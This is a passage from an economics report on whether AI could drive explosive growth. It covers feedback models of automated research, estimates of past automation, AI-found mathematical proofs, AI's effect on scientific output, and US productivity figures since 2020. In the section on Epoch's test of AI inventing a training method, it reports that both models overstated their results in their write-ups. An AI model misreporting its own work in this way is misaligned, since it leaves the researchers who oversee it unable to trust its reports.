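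Both estimates are very uncertain. Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of plausible values, and in 49% of them both returns were above 1. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, because the inputs are too poorly known. Published estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten, and learning the true value would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs.

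The capability estimate also depends on how METR's 96 timed tasks are distributed by length. METR chose the tasks to test AI, so they may not represent a researcher's work over a year, which includes long projects with no clear definition of success. But even with the least favorable distribution Tadepalli considered, the capability return is about 1.4 if the other inputs stay the same.

The efficiency return corresponds to *a* in the two-sector condition. When *a* is just below 1, software progress almost sustains itself, and a small contribution from other sectors is enough to make growth explosive. That may be why so little automation elsewhere produces a singularity in the simulation by Davidson's team. At 0.45, the low end of Tadepalli's range, software would need a far larger contribution from other sectors.

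### How much past growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti based their forecast on a longer history of automation. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far businesses had automated each one at different dates, a measurement they themselves call "heroic". By its estimates, machines did 33% of tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. On average, businesses automated about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

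They then divided TFP growth into two parts:

TFP growth = baseline growth + capital's share of income × machines' lead

The machines' lead is how much faster machines improve at their tasks than people do at theirs. Baseline growth includes people's own improvement and everything else that raises TFP. For private business since 1950, TFP growth of 1.2 percentage points a year roughly equals baseline growth of −0.1 points plus 0.35 times a machines' lead of 3.6 points. The machines' lead therefore accounts for almost all TFP growth.

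The baseline is so low because automation can raise output per worker even if nobody gets better at anything. When machines take over some tasks, people can concentrate on the rest. With an elasticity of 0.3, this effect explains about 2.4 points a year of growth in labor's productivity, slightly more than the 2.3 points in the data. Jones and Tonetti think it is plausible that people have barely improved. They suggest that a college graduate without a computer is probably not much better at inverting a matrix today than in 1950.

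They estimate that without further automation after 1950, businesses would have lost 87% of TFP growth, or about 1 percentage point a year. Machines would have kept improving at the tasks they already did, making those tasks extremely cheap. As a result, capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero by 2023 instead of rising to 42%, so further improvements to machines would have added very little.

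The size of the loss depends on assumptions about substitution and the pace of automation.

| Assumption | Machines' lead (points a year) | TFP growth lost |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of 0.1 | 2.2 | 57% |
| Elasticity of 0.3 (main estimate) | 3.6 | 87% |
| Elasticity of 0.5 | 6.2 | 134% |
| Elasticity of 0.3, automation half as fast | 0.1 | Not given |

A loss above 100% means that TFP would have fallen. The last row is more worrying. If ChatGPT overstated the pace of automation by a factor of two, the machines' lead almost disappears and the data no longer show that automation was behind most growth. (The figures for the lead are minimums, so automation could still have been important.)

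The results have also changed between versions. Jones and Tonetti's January 2026 draft put the machines' lead at 5 points or more across industries, and the March version put it at 3 or more. *Past Automation and Future AI* (Balsinde, 2026), a summary of a talk the two economists gave in February, credits automation with around half of past growth.

### Two simulations of the future

In their forecasts, Jones and Tonetti let businesses automate research as well as production. New ideas improve machines faster than they improve people, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output funds more research. They assume an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3 and, following Bloom and colleagues, a β of 3.

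The model has two versions. In the first, machines across the economy keep improving at the rate they have in private business since 1950. In the second, they improve as quickly as they did in the computer industry between 1987 and 2017.

| | Past patterns continue | Whole economy behaves like computing |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead (points a year) | 3.6 | 9.5 |
| Growth at the start, in 2020 | 2.0% | 4.2% |
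| Strength of feedback, Φ | 0.95 | 2.06 |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | Infinite income before 2060 |

Φ measures what the economy gets back from research. If output rises by 1% and research spending rises with it, the resulting ideas eventually raise output per person by Φ%. When Φ is above 1, each round of growth leads to a larger one, and growth explodes. In the case where human tasks dwindle toward zero but never quite disappear,

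Φ = (λ ÷ β) × [θ_L + θ_K × s ÷ (1 − s)]

θ_L and θ_K are the percentage gains in people's and machines' productivity from 1% more ideas, and s is capital's long-run share of income. The share appears as s ÷ (1 − s) because better machines raise output, which pays for more machines. Based on past patterns, λ is 1, β is 3, θ_L is 0.5, θ_K is 4.13 and s ÷ (1 − s) is about 0.57, so Φ is (1 ÷ 3) × (0.5 + 4.13 × 0.57), or 0.95. In the computing version, θ_K is 9.96 and Φ is 2.06.

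If past patterns continue, incomes in 2060 will be only 13% higher than under constant growth. But when Φ is below 1, long-run growth is Φ × population growth ÷ (1 − Φ). If the population grows by 1% a year, as Jones and Tonetti assume, that is 19% a year. Even their slow forecast eventually leads to extraordinary growth, though only after many decades.

This long-run result is very sensitive to the model's assumptions. If AI made ideas slightly easier to find, so that β fell from 3 to 2.8, Φ would be 1.02 and growth would eventually explode. With slower population growth, the 19% would shrink in proportion. If people always had to do 3% of tasks, growth would fall toward 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. If machines could eventually do everything, income would become infinite in about two centuries, according to Balsinde. But for the next 75 years all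 these paths look almost identical, so we could learn very little from growth figures about which one the economy was on.

In the computing version, growth exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. A later version in Jones's May 2026 slides reaches 13% by 2040. These dates already look too early, because the simulation starts with growth of over 4% in 2020, while the output of American private business grew by only 2.6% in 2025. The 2060 explosion is better read as coming about 40 years after machines throughout the economy start improving like computers. It also requires that machines can eventually do every essential task without people.

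### Why one explosion takes six years and the other forty

Even the faster forecast by Jones and Tonetti is much slower than the simulation by Davidson's team. The speed of automation probably explains most of the gap. Davidson's team starts with software research fully automated, whereas Jones and Tonetti assume that people gradually hand over tasks to machines throughout the economy, from research to nursing. The table compares Jones and Tonetti's historical rates of automation with the rate that Tadepalli's figures imply for AI research.

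| Kind of work | Fall in tasks left to people each year | Time for those tasks to halve |
|---|---|---|
| Private business, 1950–2023 (Jones and Tonetti) | 1.7% | 41 years |
| Computers and electronics, 1987–2017 (Jones and Tonetti) | 4.2% | 17 years |
| AI research, from better software alone (Tadepalli) | 69% | 7 months |

Both sets of figures could be about right, because they describe different work. METR's tasks mostly involve software, where AI has improved fastest. Jones and Tonetti expect that for at least several decades people will keep doing some tasks, such as rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. The forecasts would differ much less if researchers knew how quickly automation spreads from software to tasks like these.

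Output also depends heavily on how easily tasks can substitute for one another. Suppose machines could do an unlimited amount of the work that accounts for 95% of costs, while people kept doing the other 5% as before. Total output would be 3.6 times as high with the elasticity of substitution of 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use, and about 108 times as high with the 0.61 that Tadepalli uses.

People would not all stay in the same jobs, though. If people had done all the work at first and could move freely into the remaining 5%, 20 times as many of them would be doing it. Output would then rise 72-fold even with an elasticity of 0.3. This is an upper limit, since a displaced programmer can't immediately become an electrician, but it suggests retraining could matter almost as much as the elasticity.

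Nobody has measured substitution between research tasks well enough to settle the question. Jones and Tonetti base their elasticity of 0.3 on studies of capital and labor, most of which find a value below 1. Tadepalli took 0.61 from another economic model of AI and allowed for anything from 0 to 0.83. In Tadepalli's simulations, learning the true elasticity would remove only 2% of the uncertainty about an explosion, because efficiency usually falls short before capability does. The elasticity matters far more for forecasts of the whole economy, where automation is slower.

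### The need for experiments

AI researchers still need computing power to test their ideas. Tadepalli counts the computers that run the AI researchers but not those that run their experiments, and says that a shortage of computers for experiments could prevent an explosion. AI laboratories have been rapidly expanding their computing power as well as their staff, so some of the progress that Tadepalli attributes to researchers may have come from larger experiments.

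A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year. If computing power for experiments grew equally fast, and a 1% increase in either researchers or experiments raised research output by 0.5%, then output would have grown faster than staff numbers alone suggest. That lowers the efficiency return from 1.07 to 0.82. If experiments then stayed fixed while machine researchers increased, the feedback would be only half of that, or about 0.41, far below the threshold.

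The equal split is hypothetical. According to Tadepalli, estimates of how easily researchers can substitute for computing power range from not at all to quite easily. AI researchers might also design experiments that need less computing power or learn more from each one. But the calculation shows why automating AI research might not be enough to make software progress explode.

The economic loop that Davidson and his coauthors describe is a partial answer. A growing economy can buy more computers for experiments, so software progress is not limited to what today's hardware allows. But companies need time to build chip factories and power stations, and the more slowly they build, the longer the feedback takes.

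In other fields, experiments can take years. Suppose a new drug needs four years of laboratory work and six years of trials. If AI did the laboratory work instantly, the process would still take six years, making it only 1.7 times as fast. AI could do more by choosing better candidates, so that fewer trials failed. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), the economist Benjamin Jones, who also proposed the burden of knowledge, argues that hard-to-improve steps like these limit what AI can add to research.

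Genewein and his coauthors take a middle position. They think self-improving AI could in principle produce explosive growth, but that in finite systems, such growth usually meets limits and flattens into an S-curve well before a singularity. Nobody knows at what point growth in AI research would start to slow, and an S-curve could still include several years of very rapid progress.

### Objections to the slow forecast

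In his March 2026 essay, the data scientist Dominic Coey argued that Jones and Tonetti had built a good model of past automation, but that it was unlikely to persuade people who expect AI to be different. He suggested several changes.

The most important one concerns how inventors choose which tasks to automate. In the model, new ideas improve machines at all tasks according to a fixed pattern. In practice, a task that slows the whole economy is very profitable to automate, so inventors would concentrate on it. Coey is surely right about the incentive, but it doesn't guarantee success. Companies have had strong reasons to automate nursing and construction for decades, and the tasks that remain are likely to be the hardest to automate.

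Coey also objects that the model treats all ideas alike. An idea that improves AI can speed up the search for further ideas, whereas a better tractor mostly helps farmers. Davidson and his coauthors address this by giving each research sector its own technology and letting some sectors contribute more than others to progress elsewhere.

He also questions whether historical estimates will still hold. If AI helps scientists find and combine earlier work, β could fall, and if it directs their efforts better, they may duplicate less of each other's work. Because Φ is close to 1 in the slow forecast, a small change could push it over the threshold. But that would make little difference for several decades, because feedback just above the threshold builds very slowly. A large change in the pace of automation would have a much faster effect.

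Coey's last two suggestions would make the weak links less limiting. The economy could accumulate digital workers as it accumulates machines, which would relieve the shortage of human labor. AI could also make people better at the tasks they still do. Jones and Tonetti assume that either a person or a machine does each task, so a nurse who works faster with AI's help appears in their model only if machines take over part of nursing. Coey admits that suggesting such changes is much easier than building a model that includes them.

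Bayesian Investor expects robots to match a typical person at general physical work by around 2030, and thinks this one difference explains nearly all of the gap between growth of 30% a year by 2040 and Jones and Tonetti's forecast. On this view, the elasticity between tasks stops mattering once human labor no longer limits production.

That overstates the case, because weak links do not have to be people. *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) notes that AI will not create more land or natural resources, and Bayesian Investor also expects energy to limit growth after 2030. The elasticity would still determine how much these shortages limited output. The forecast for robots is also weakly supported, because it mostly extends METR's trend from software to physical work. But the objection is right that general-purpose robots would change the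 growth forecast most. If they did arrive around 2030, past automation would be a poor guide to the following decade.

### Estimates for the next ten years

The smallest estimates come from economists who ask what AI will save on existing work. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, uses a rule that needs only two numbers:

gain in TFP = share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

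In the working paper version of *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year. MIT Sloan reports that he expected AI to be able to do only about 5% of tasks profitably within that time. Together, the two estimates imply an average saving of about 13% on each of those tasks. He expected GDP to rise by about 1% in total.

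Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's choices of data in 2024 and got a figure about ten times as large. Jones and Tonetti give that figure as 0.7 percentage points a year, or about 7% over a decade. The estimates differ so much because the rule multiplies two uncertain numbers, the share of tasks AI affects and the saving on each. If AI affected 20% of tasks and saved 35% on each, the gain would be 7%.

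These differences would be easy to notice. Official American TFP growth was 0.8% in 2025. An extra 0.07 points a year would be hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations, while an extra 0.7 would nearly double the growth rate. The slow forecast by Jones and Tonetti falls between the two. In it, income per person grows an average of about 0.3 points a year faster than its old trend until 2060.

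Acemoglu's estimate is more likely to be too low than too high. It depends on which tasks AI can do profitably, and that can change quickly when the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles about every four months. The rule also counts savings on existing work but not the discoveries AI might help to make. New drugs or materials could take more than ten years to affect productivity, so a small gain this decade would be compatible with much faster growth later. But if AI had fully automated software research early in the decade, a small gain would be much harder to reconcile with the six-year simulation.

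## What AI has changed in research so far

Forecasts of AI's effect on growth depend on how much research AI can do, and far more evidence about this emerged in 2026 than in any earlier year. AI solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades. It did worse when it had to invent a new method or do a research group's everyday work. Across science, researchers who use AI publish more papers, but it is much less clear that they make more important discoveries.

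### Proofs that a computer can check

In 1859, Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis that certain points where a particular function equals zero all lie on a single line. The function helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, the company's model. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after running it through several independent checking programs.

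Progress had been slow until that summer. The best partial result, from 2020, covered about 42% of the points. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) report in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* that in August an unreleased version of Claude raised this to more than 66%, after an Anthropic employee with no mathematical training asked it to attempt the hypothesis. Three months later, Alpöge's proof covered all the points.

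Few people expected a full proof so soon. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Forecasters with strong track records had put the chance of anyone solving another Millennium Prize problem by the end of the year at 10%.

Those prize problems are a useful test of pace because the Clay Mathematics Institute chose all seven in 2000, too early to have picked them to suit AI. Mathematicians solved one in the next 25 years. In September 2026, about ten thousand OpenAI agents solved a version of a second problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. The Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

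The Riemann proof also bears on why research gets harder. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's comment that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Hardly anyone could master that much in a career, a difficulty Benjamin Jones calls the burden of knowledge. Huebner suggested that innovation might be slowing because of the limits of the human brain, not because people are running out of things to discover. Those limits now look like a large part of the explanation, at least in mathematics.

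Human expertise still mattered. Alpöge guided Claude for months, although OpenAI got most of the several hundred results it released in October from a single prompt each.

### What the proofs are worth

An October result in computer science shows how wide the gap between discovery and practical value can be. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps for n numbers. Finding the shortest route between every pair of n points in a network takes about n³ steps. Computer scientists had long assumed that nobody could lower either exponent, and they used this to argue that many other problems were hard too.

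*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted the assumptions that 3SUM requires essentially quadratic time and APSP essentially cubic time, lowering the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. Claude discovered the algorithm, and the two researchers simplified and strengthened it.

For a list of a billion numbers, the new exponent saves 1.6% of the steps. Saving half would take a list of about 10³⁷⁶ numbers, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. These figures ignore fixed overheads, which probably make the new algorithm slower than the old one on any real computer, so its direct economic value is close to zero for now. The algorithm could still matter later, because the same technique speeds up many related problems, including one biologists solve to compare RNA structures, and other researchers may find larger savings.

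Alman and Vassilevska Williams had already tried approaches similar to the algorithm's, using other algebraic identities, but failed. Vassilevska Williams later gave two publicly available Claude models a student's 2023 notes on the approach and a 1982 paper containing a suitable identity. Both models found the key algorithm in just over an hour. Without the notes, neither got past the first step in three tries.

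This was a small test, but it suggests that AI can finish good ideas that people have put aside. A backlog of such ideas could produce many discoveries quickly and then run low. If much of the progress in 2026 came from this backlog, the pace might later slow, unless AI also gets better at starting new lines of research.

The practical value of the other proofs is also uncertain. In 2026, AI proved a conjecture about quantum computing that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had posed with Andris Ambainis in 2009. Aaronson (2026) says in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that the proof does not change how anyone builds quantum computers. Mathematicians had believed the Riemann hypothesis for decades and had already written hundreds of papers and books on its consequences, so confirming it changes little outside mathematics.

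Any wider benefit is more likely to come from the methods in these proofs, which people must first understand. Written versions of Alpöge's proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. When OpenAI released its October results, Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that apparently no human had yet understood almost any of the proofs. But understanding can come quickly. *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026) appeared in the same month as the original.

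Pure mathematics has sometimes become useful only after a long delay, as when number theory became a basis for internet encryption. The 2026 results are strong evidence that mathematical discovery has sped up, but we can infer very little from them about when, or how much, the economy will benefit.

### Research without a ready-made question

A mathematician can give AI a precise statement and ask for a proof, but in most research someone has to decide what is worth trying and judge whether the result matters.

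The research group Epoch AI tested whether AI could invent something new in its own field. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how AI models tried to match a training method that people had recently published but the models had never seen, in which an AI model learns from its own earlier mistakes. After experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models also overstated their results in their write-ups.

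The comparison is demanding because Epoch chose a human method that had succeeded. Most people who tried to invent a better training method that year probably did no better than the models. The test therefore shows that these models could not match a successful research team, but not how they compare with a typical one. It also covers only one invention.

Gusev and Bernal Neira gave AI agents a topic or a whole field, access to papers and computing tools, and an instruction to make useful progress. Within weeks the agents had written research notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimization theory and physical science. The researchers found no major scientific error in what they checked, but they estimated that a full review would take them months. Without that review, nobody knows how many of the results are both new and useful.

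Results on everyday research work are also mixed. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) graded AI on tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as planning research projects, and the best models averaged 65%. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

AI models may soon stop failing in these ways. In a METR update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

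### More papers, but on fewer topics

In the largest study of AI's effect on science, Hao and colleagues (2026) analyzed 41.3 million natural science papers published between 1980 and 2025. As Castellacci and colleagues report, scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not and received 4.84 times as many citations. But AI adoption reduced the range of topics that scientists studied by 4.63% and engagement between scientists by 22%.

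AI probably did not triple anyone's output, because scientists with large teams, plenty of data and good computing facilities publish more anyway and are also more likely to use AI. Most of the study period came before chatbots, so the results are largely about older kinds of machine learning. The narrowing of topics is small, and some of it could be sensible if scientists moved to more promising ones. It is a problem if they moved mainly because data were easy to get.

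Castellacci and colleagues also cite an analysis of 2.1 million preprints (papers posted before peer review) that linked the use of language models to increases in output of 23.7% to 89.3%, depending on the field and the author's background. The gains were especially large for people whose first language isn't English, which suggests that AI often helped with writing more than with discovery. The analysis also found an influx of papers that were more complex in style but weaker in substance.

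Mathematicians have also been posting more papers. Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research*, counted 47,127 listings in the mathematics section of the preprint server arXiv from January to August 2026, up 33.5% from the same months of 2025. They expected 42,113 based on trends in other fields, so the actual count was 11.9% higher. Researchers in those fields use AI too, so this comparison may understate AI's effect on the number of listings, and it doesn't measure the value of the papers.

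Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026) also looked at quality in *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, scoring more than a million papers on their novelty and how often other researchers cited them. Papers that used AI were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely to rank in the top tenth, a large difference given that only about 10 percent of all papers can rank there. Papers that applied existing AI tools did best at combining existing knowledge in unusual ways, while those that adapted AI to their own field did relatively better at introducing new concepts.

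This is the most encouraging evidence from science as a whole, but it doesn't prove that AI made the papers better. Stronger researchers may have adopted AI first, and AI papers may have attracted citations because the subject was fashionable. One of the citation measures covers ten years, and no paper written with a modern language model is that old.

### When AI widens research and when it narrows it

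AI sometimes steers scientists toward less familiar topics. AlphaFold2, a system from Google DeepMind, predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. Hill and Stein (2026), as summarized in *Bridging Distant Ideas*, found that after its introduction, basic research increased on proteins whose structures had been unknown, relative to those with already known structures. This makes sense because AlphaFold2 filled gaps in the data that had made some proteins harder to study. AI that works well only where data are already plentiful gives scientists an incentive to stay with familiar topics.

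The economist Joshua Gans has modeled how the effect could depend on AI's ability. In his models, AI fills gaps between things people already know. When it can fill only small gaps, it makes work in well-understood areas easier, so scientists choose more incremental projects. They turn to more novel research only when AI is capable enough. Even then, growth could slow, because scattered discoveries leave larger gaps between known facts.

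*Bridging Distant Ideas* models competing companies that use AI for research. At first, AI helps them combine ideas from distant fields, so they attempt more radical inventions. As AI takes over more of the research, rivals replace each invention sooner. A risky project then has less time to earn back its cost, and companies may return to safer improvements.

The two accounts emphasize different motives, so both could be right in different settings. A university scientist might respond to what AI makes easy, while a drug company might respond to how long it can expect to profit. Neither model shows how strong these effects are in practice.

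### Experiments, data and review

Outside mathematics, researchers usually have to test an idea in the physical world. A computer can check a long proof in hours or days, but researchers have to make and test a new material to find out whether it works. Gusev and Bernal Neira's agents proposed laboratory experiments in a sixth area, but nobody had run them. Robotic laboratories could shorten the wait, though they would still need equipment, materials and time.

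Clinical trials would still take years even if AI made the laboratory work instant, so any improvement would not show up at first in drug approvals, one of the measures Bloom's team used. Early counts of drug candidates, on the other hand, could overstate AI's contribution if it produces many more candidates without raising the share that work.

Lack of data also holds AI back. *Bridging Distant Ideas* cites research that found AI helped most with moderately novel drugs, and at drug companies with enough specialist knowledge to reject false leads. Very novel drugs are harder because there is less earlier evidence to learn from, and more computing power can't replace the missing measurements.

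Finally, scientists have to check AI's output, which takes up some of the time it saves them. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a survey of 637 American and British scientists in which 46% of those who saved time with AI spent more than a quarter of that time checking. A scientist who saves eight hours a week and spends three of them checking still gains five hours, but this doesn't count the work that AI creates for journal reviewers and readers.

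The work of checking research may be growing fast. Castellacci and colleagues cite an audit of 2.5 million medical papers that found one invented reference for every 277 papers in early 2026, up from one for every 2,828 in 2023. AI can also help with checking. In mathematics, Lean already does much of it, but biologists have no similar program for determining whether an experiment measured the right thing.

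### How to tell whether research productivity has risen

Economists calculate research productivity by dividing results by effort, and AI makes effort harder to define. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof shows how much the definition matters. Ten thousand agents worked for 88 hours each, a total of 880,000 hours. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite an outside estimate that the computing would have cost a customer up to about $10 million and cost OpenAI about $1 million. The table converts each figure into years of work by a human researcher, assuming that one costs $100,000 a year and works 2,000 hours.

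| How effort is counted | Researcher-years |
|---|---|
| Hours worked by agents | 440 |
| Highest estimated price to a customer | 100 |
| Estimated cost to OpenAI | 10 |

None of these figures includes the cost of developing the model or the earlier human research that it used.

Counting AI agents as researchers could make research productivity seem to collapse even during rapid progress. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an upper-bound estimate that nearly two billion AI agents could soon exist. If one in a hundred did research, that would add nearly 20 million researchers to the count. Spending is a better measure of what society gives up for discoveries, as long as it includes computing and a share of the cost of developing AI models.

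Research productivity would then rise only if results improved proportionally more than spending. Suppose crop yields grow by 1.5% a year, and spending on crop research, including AI, grows 10% a year faster than researchers' wages. After five years, research effort is 61% higher, so yields would have to be growing by more than 2.4% a year for research productivity to have risen. Bloom's team found that research productivity in the American economy had fallen by about 5% a year for decades, so even several years without a fall would be notable.

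The same calculation would work for chip density or for years of life saved by new treatments. In medicine, a rise in the share of drugs that succeed in trials would be an earlier sign, provided companies did not choose easier targets. In mathematics, researchers could agree on a list of open problems in advance and record how much computing every attempt used, including the failures. Announcements of successful proofs leave out the computing used on problems that AI failed to solve.

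A funding agency could test whether AI improves research by giving AI tools and computing time to randomly chosen laboratories and comparing them with the others several years later. Independent experts could judge the discoveries without knowing which laboratories had received the tools. Random assignment would avoid the main weakness of the studies by Hao's and Ding's teams, which is that scientists decided for themselves whether to use AI.

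## What productivity figures have shown since 2020

If AI makes ordinary work more efficient, the gain should eventually appear in the productivity statistics. American output per hour has grown faster since the pandemic, averaging 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% from 2007 to 2019, according to *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (Times of Oman, 2026), a news story on the official release. Growth in total factor productivity (TFP) also rose, from 0.6% a year in 2007–19 to 1.0% in 2019–25, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Economists disagree about how much of the faster growth will last and whether AI caused any of it.

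The yearly figures, mostly from FRED, cover private business outside farming. The TFP figure for 2020 is a rough estimate based on the Bureau's six-year average.

| Year | Growth in output per hour (%) | TFP growth (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5.5 | about −0.6 |
| 2021 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| 2022 | −1.6 | −1.1 |
| 2023 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| 2024 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| 2025 | 2.2 | 0.8 |

The pandemic distorted productivity figures for the first three years. In 2020 businesses laid off mainly less-skilled workers, so the remaining workforce was more skilled on average and had more equipment for each hour worked. Output per hour jumped, but TFP, which adjusts for both changes, fell slightly. Businesses rehired in 2021 and TFP rebounded. Syverson (2026) thinks the rise and fall in output per hour was mostly a statistical illusion caused by such shifts, and dates the real pickup from mid-2022.

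Growth in total factor productivity (TFP) halved between 2023 and 2025, while output per hour kept growing by more than 2% a year. In 2025, TFP contributed 0.8 percentage points to growth in output per hour, more capital per hour worked contributed 0.9, and a more skilled workforce contributed 0.4.

The 0.8% is a preliminary estimate from March 2026, and revisions can matter. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first put 2024 TFP growth in private business at 1.3% and later raised it to 1.5%. In November 2026 it released figures by industry, which Targeted News Service summarized. TFP rose in only 7 of 19 major industries in 2025, compared with 13 of 21 in 2024 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Productivity*). Output per hour has held up better, rising 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, 2026).

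### Brynjolfsson's case that the gains have arrived

In February 2026, Brynjolfsson wrote in the *Financial Times* that AI's effect on productivity was finally visible, an argument summarized in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026). The government had just cut its estimate of the jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while GDP seemed to be growing at an annual rate of 3.7% in the fourth quarter. If so few extra workers produced so much extra output, productivity must have risen quickly. Brynjolfsson estimated that it grew about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the average of the previous decade. He thought firms were moving from the AI investment phase of his J-curve to a "harvest phase".

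The official figures turned out lower. FloorDaily's *Labor Productivity Rose 1.8% in Q4 2025* (2026) reports that labor productivity grew 2.1% in 2025 as a whole, or 2.5% from the fourth quarter of 2024 to the fourth quarter of 2025. Business output grew at an annual rate of only 1.5% in that quarter.

The revision to employment may also be too large. Fleming (2026), in *Q1 2026*, points out that statisticians correct their payroll survey using unemployment insurance records, which leave out unauthorized immigrants. If those immigrants are still working, the revision removes hours they worked and makes productivity look too high. But this can't explain much of the pickup. The 403,000 jobs it removed are about a quarter of 1% of American employment, so restoring all of them would lower productivity growth in 2025 by roughly a quarter of a percentage point.

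The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* notes that Brynjolfsson has a business interest in the question because he cofounded Workhelix, a company that helps businesses adopt AI. Daniel Rock, his coauthor on the J-curve, also cofounded the company. That doesn't make the argument wrong, and Brynjolfsson did warn that confirming a trend would take several more periods of growth.

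Rock's view is slightly different. *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, by another of the company's founders, reports that Rock credits the machine learning of the 2010s for the recent gains and thinks generative AI is still too new to show up in the figures.

### Luck's case that firms are shedding spare workers

Philip Luck, an economist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, offered a different explanation in July 2026. In CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, he argues that firms kept more workers than they needed in 2020 and 2021 because they expected demand to recover sooner than it did. They have since reduced this surplus, so output per hour has risen without any new technology.

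Labor input grew about 1.3 percentage points a year more slowly through 2025 than in 2013–19, while output growth barely changed. Luck accepts that these figures can't identify the cause, because a technology that replaced workers would produce the same pattern. He therefore compared industries and found that growth in hours slowed most after 2021 in those that had kept the most surplus labor until then. He also notes that capital grew more slowly than in 2013–19, which would be odd if firms were investing heavily in machines to replace people.

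The industry pattern is good evidence that some firms were shedding surplus workers, but whether they had enough to explain the whole pickup is less clear. If they did, output per hour should have been unusually low in 2022, before firms cut those workers. But in the table, it was about 1% above the level implied by growth of 1.5% a year since 2019.

Li (2026), in *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation*, reports that unemployment has stayed close to 4.1% since late 2024, because the supply of workers slowed along with demand for them. This is another difficulty for the view that firms were mainly getting rid of people they didn't need, since that should have raised unemployment.

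Slow growth in the workforce also weakens Luck's comparison with the 1990s. From 1995 to 2000, output growth rose from its usual 3% a year to about 5%, and he sees no such acceleration now. But hours worked were growing then and are nearly flat today, so output could grow 5% a year only if productivity also grew about 5%, far faster than in the 1990s.

### How much comes from equipment and effort

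Luck's best evidence is utilization-adjusted TFP, which removes the effect of working existing people and machines harder. It grew by only 0.07% over the four quarters to early 2026, while output per hour grew by about 2.5%. The San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), updated in August, shows that it fell by 0.42% over the four quarters to mid-2026.

These short-run figures are noisy. They imply that American technology got about 1% worse in the first half of 2026, which is hard to believe. Li's averages cover longer periods and are more reliable.

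| Annual growth (%) | 1996–2004 | 2005–2022 | 2023 to mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per hour | 3.3 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Utilization-adjusted TFP | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

Output per hour has grown one percentage point a year faster since 2023, but adjusted TFP accounts for only a fifth of the increase. Capital investment and heavier use of people and machines together contributed 1.3 points a year, nearly double their earlier contribution. Adjusted TFP accounted for well over half of all growth in output per hour during the 1996–2004 boom.

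This doesn't rule out a contribution from AI. Some of its benefits may be counted under investment in servers and software, and the J-curve implies that TFP growth looks too low while firms are still reorganizing. But firms can't keep working their people harder every year, and extra capital eventually brings smaller gains, so growth of 2.5% will be hard to sustain unless adjusted TFP grows faster.

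### Whether industries that use AI have gained more

If AI had caused the pickup, productivity should have improved most in the industries that use AI most. Luck tried six measures of exposure to AI, including one based on about two million conversations with Claude. None predicted where growth in hours worked slowed after 2022 or where productivity grew faster. However, his industry productivity data end in 2024, before businesses began to use AI agents widely.

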